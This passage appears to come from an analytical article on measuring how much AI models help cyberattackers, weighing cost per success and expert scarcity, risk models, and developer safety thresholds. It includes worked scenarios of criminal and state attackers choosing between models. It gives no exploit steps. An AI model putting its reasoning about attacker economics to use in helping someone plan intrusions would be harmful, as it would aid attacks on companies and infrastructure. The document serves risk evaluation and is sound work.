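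Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now very old, on 50 challenges. It solved 11. It succeeded on 40% of tasks in operational security (avoiding detection and identification) and 30% in malware development, but only 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers speed and scale. The model could run only 30 commands per challenge, which may partly explain the low rates.

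A model can solve a task and still cost more than a person, so solve rates alone don't measure savings. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring time, reliability, the expertise the operator still needs, and whether the AI can repeat a task across many targets. They hope to combine such measures into a "cost differential score" for each model.

The human cost estimates account for scarcity only through the salary, which is the same for every phase. Ten days of routine scanning and ten days of work on rare industrial software would each cost about $19,000. If the few people who know that software charge five times as much, their work makes up 83% of the combined cost instead of half. An evaluator could correct this by pricing each skill separately, but would still need to estimate how long an attacker takes to find the specialist, because the method assumes a capable person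 is already available.

### Counting attackers and attempts

The four-factor risk models mentioned earlier have a more natural place for scarcity, in the numbers of actors and attempts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

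They distinguish efficacy uplift, an increase in the probability of success, from volume uplift, an increase in the number of attacks that actors can launch. Target uplift is a third kind, an improved ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims. In terms of the first two factors,

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) / (actors × attempts per actor, without AI)

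If AI raises the number of criminal groups from 100 to 150, and each group's attempts from 10 a year to 20, volume uplift is 3.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, including ransomware and infrastructure disruption. They used a scale of attackers from amateurs to the most capable institutions carrying out their top-priority operations. They first estimated the risk with little or no AI, then asked how each factor in that estimate would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

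Nine cybersecurity experts answered that question for one scenario. They gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To produce more estimates, Murray and colleagues prompted language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A simulation then drew values at random from the estimated ranges and combined them into a range for the total damage.

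In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. This is weak evidence against a simple rule that AI helps most where experts are hardest to hire. However, these are estimates rather than observations, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

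The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of actors and attempts, than for the probability of success. The simulated experts agreed closely with the human experts about probabilities but often predicted much less uplift in quantities. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the factors that hiring difficulty affects most. Experts might find it easier to answer narrower questions, such as how many people could do a particular job and what they would charge.

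The models also take benchmark scores as input, so two AI systems with the same score would get the same estimate, even if one cost a hundred times as much to run. Adding the cost per success would let an evaluator tell them apart.

Attackers won't necessarily use an AI system just because it lowers costs or requires little skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* lists four factors that influence adoption: whether AI makes an operation cheaper, lets attackers run many operations at once, requires little expertise, and evades defences at least as well as existing methods.

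Phishing shows why evaluations need to estimate adoption separately. Language models write fluent phishing emails cheaply, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A separate industry count fell suddenly that year, and the group behind it attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 shows that low adoption in one year is weak evidence about later years.

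### What developers' thresholds count

Evaluators often choose tests to check whether a model has crossed a threshold in its developer's safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. Some thresholds refer to scale or scarce experts, while others describe only the hardest task a model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one threshold for scale and another mainly for peak performance. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems in use, with no human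 help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

A model can increase the scale of attacks before it can defeat the best defences. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" and that the model failed every run on AISI's hardest network. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach "Critical".

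OpenAI has not always described "High" in terms of scale. In a later post on cyber resilience, it described models at this level as able to develop working exploits against well-defended systems or help with complex, stealthy intrusions. An agent that cheaply breaks into thousands of badly defended shops might not meet that description, even though it would remove a bottleneck.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to the argument from scarcity in its rule for deciding which kinds of risk to track. The harm must be impossible with the tools of about 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An evaluator could apply the same test to a particular model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also mentions "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as one way that AI could enable large-scale attacks. These definitions may change, because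 OpenAI was rewriting its main framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic assesses under a separate compliance framework that sorts models' capabilities into tiers. But the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons explicitly depends on hiring. It applies to AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop them. With such a model, a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists (the policy gives "hundreds" as an example).

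Evaluators could adapt this definition to hacking. It specifies the attacker's resources, the kind of expert that AI replaces and roughly how many of those experts exist. RAND's estimate of 300 to 3,000 top exploit writers suggests that some hacking skills are about as rare. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research also limits price. One way to meet that threshold is for AI to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Without such a limit, a $100 exploit and a $1 million exploit could count equally toward a cyber threshold.

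Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Rodriguez and colleagues describe using it after their cost analysis to develop safeguards for the phases of an attack where AI helps.

### What a report could add

None of these methods requires an evaluator to publish all the figures needed to compare AI with hiring. Five items would cover most of them:

| Item | What the evaluator would report |
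|---|---|
| Human skill matched | Who does the same work equally well, and how the evaluator chose them |
| Number of such people | A range, and the share who might work for the attacker |
| Cost and delay of hiring | Pay, search costs and waiting time, for one person and for many |
| AI cost per success | All spending on successful and failed runs, plus set-up and access |
| Limits on parallel use | What stops extra copies from adding successes, and at what number |

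Even the best-documented cases lack much of this information. The university experiment gives a reasonable idea of the skill level ARTEMIS matched and what one professional at that level costs. But nobody measured how long it would take to hire a hundred such professionals, or what a hundred copies of ARTEMIS would achieve on a hundred networks.

An evaluator could measure how much adding copies of an agent helps by giving 1, 10 and 100 copies the same large set of targets. If 100 copies cost 100 times as much as one but succeed only 30 times as often, the cost per success more than triples. The evaluator could then check whether the copies ran out of vulnerable targets, set off alarms or repeated one another's failures.

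The report should also give the date of its baseline. OpenAI's tracking rule uses the tools of about 2021, and Anthropic's weapons threshold uses the best AI models of 2023. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point changes so gradually that nobody notices how much AI has improved. If each of ten models raises attackers' output by 30% over the previous one, each increase looks modest, but the total is almost fourteenfold. A comparison with the previous model is still useful for deciding whether to release the new one.

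### Two models and two attackers

Suppose model A can do what only top experts can, and breaks into well-defended companies at $2,000 per success. Model B does the work of a median professional, and breaks into poorly defended small companies at $20 per success. A test of peak performance would rank A as more dangerous.

A criminal group has $10,000 and no experts, and nobody with the right skills will work for it. It can break into five well-defended companies with A or 500 small companies with B. Let each small company lose $10,000. The ranking then depends on how much a well-defended company loses:

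| Harm per well-defended company | Total harm with A | Total harm with B |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $20 million | $100 million | $5 million |

Each success with model A costs 100 times as much as one with model B, so A is worse only if each of its successes does more than 100 times as much harm. Limits on parallel use change this threshold. If the group can negotiate with only 50 victims and attacks no more than that, B causes at most $500,000 of harm, and A is worse if each of its successes does more than 10 times as much harm as one of B's.

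Hiring barely affects the harm that B adds. If the group could have paid a median professional $1,200 per break-in, it would have managed eight break-ins without AI, and B would add 492 instead of 500. B's uplift ratio would be about 63 with hiring, but it is undefined without hiring because the baseline is zero. Evaluators should therefore report the number of additional successes as well as any ratio.

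Now consider a state agency with ten top experts, each paid $250,000 a year, who together break into 40 well-defended organisations annually. It has no interest in small companies for their own sake. How much each model adds depends on what the agency wants and how its experts spend their time:

| Agency's situation | Break-ins added by A | Break-ins added by B |
|---|---|---|
| It already carries out every attack it wants | 0 | 0 |
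| It wants 60, and its experts do only expert work | 20 | 0 |
| It wants 60, and its experts spend a third of their time on routine work | 20 | 20 |

In the last case, B takes over the routine work. The experts previously achieved 40 break-ins in two-thirds of their time, so they can achieve 60 with all of it. A model with only median skill can therefore be as useful as one with top skill if the attacker already employs the people who do the rest. In the first case, A could still save the agency money, because each break-in costs $62,500 in expert pay, but it wouldn't cause more attacks unless the agency spent the savings on them.

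Model B can therefore be more dangerous than A in the criminal group's hands, while A is at least as dangerous as B in the agency's. A developer that restricts only one of them should also consider how attackers would respond. If the group earns $50,000 from each well-defended company and $200 from each small one, it makes $250,000 with A and $100,000 with B, so it will choose A if it can use both. Taking A away would make the group switch to B, which in the top row of the harm table would double the harm from $2.5 million to $5 million.

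### Is it worth weighting for scarcity?

Bug bounty estimates of the elasticity of supply differ so much that the pay needed to double the number of reports ranges from about 10 to 1,000 times the present rate. An evaluator can check whether this uncertainty changes the answer. It doesn't for the criminal group above, which cannot hire anyone at any price it can afford.

Suppose the agency tried to get the extra 20 break-ins by hiring, and had to give all its experts the same raise. By the earlier formula for scaling up, each extra break-in would cost about $90,000 if the elasticity were 3 and $1.3 million if it were 0.2. Model A, at $2,000, is at least 45 times cheaper. The elasticity matters much more when AI costs nearly as much as a person, as the better version of ARTEMIS did. An evaluator could report the result for a low and a high elasticity and say whether the conclusion changes.

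For a buyer who can hire freely at the going rate, wages already include scarcity, so a weight for rare skills would count it twice. This isn't true for a buyer who can't hire freely. Reporting prices and available quantities separately lets the evaluator compare prices for the first buyer and count the work the second can obtain.

More seriously, a combined score can hide a dangerous extreme. A one in 1,000 chance of a $5 billion disaster has the same expected cost as 500 certain losses of $10,000, but a government might be able to absorb only the small losses. A single case can also greatly change an average. In estimates by Rodriguez and colleagues, actions on objectives cost an average of $525,000 across the case studies, but only $16,500 without the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds.

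Evaluators should therefore weight for scarcity as well as test peak performance. OpenAI's two levels show one way to do this, since a model can reach "High" by removing bottlenecks to scale and "Critical" through what it can do at its best. A cheap and widely useful model then needs safeguards even if its best result is ordinary, and so does one that most attackers can't afford if its best result is exceptional.

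The experts needed for human baselines are scarce too, and this is the hardest objection to answer in practice. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that they cannot recruit real attackers and must use students or professionals, whose motives differ. Specialists can also cost too much, so one researcher who wanted to study lawyers recruited law students instead. A baseline that uses whoever is available will tend to understate what the best people can do.

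Evaluators can make better use of the experts they find. Paskov and colleagues report proposals for shared libraries of tasks, which would let several organisations split the cost of a baseline. Evaluators could also assign experts first to tasks where AI and people cost about the same, because a more accurate baseline is most likely to change the conclusion there. For other tasks, estimates like those from Google's ten experts may be enough.

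Trials could also test hiring directly. Some studies already let participants who don't have AI consult human experts. A cyber trial could give one group AI, another ordinary software, and a third ordinary software plus $2,000 per person to spend on help. With 40 people in the third group, the help would cost at most $80,000. The difference in results between the first and third groups would measure AI's advantage over hiring, at least for people who can hire openly.

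Evaluators can learn even from failed recruitment if they keep records of it. If an evaluator offers 100 specialists $200 an hour and only five can start within a month, the response roughly measures the delay and cost a lawful buyer would face. A criminal group would probably find fewer willing people, and a state agency with its own training programme might find more.
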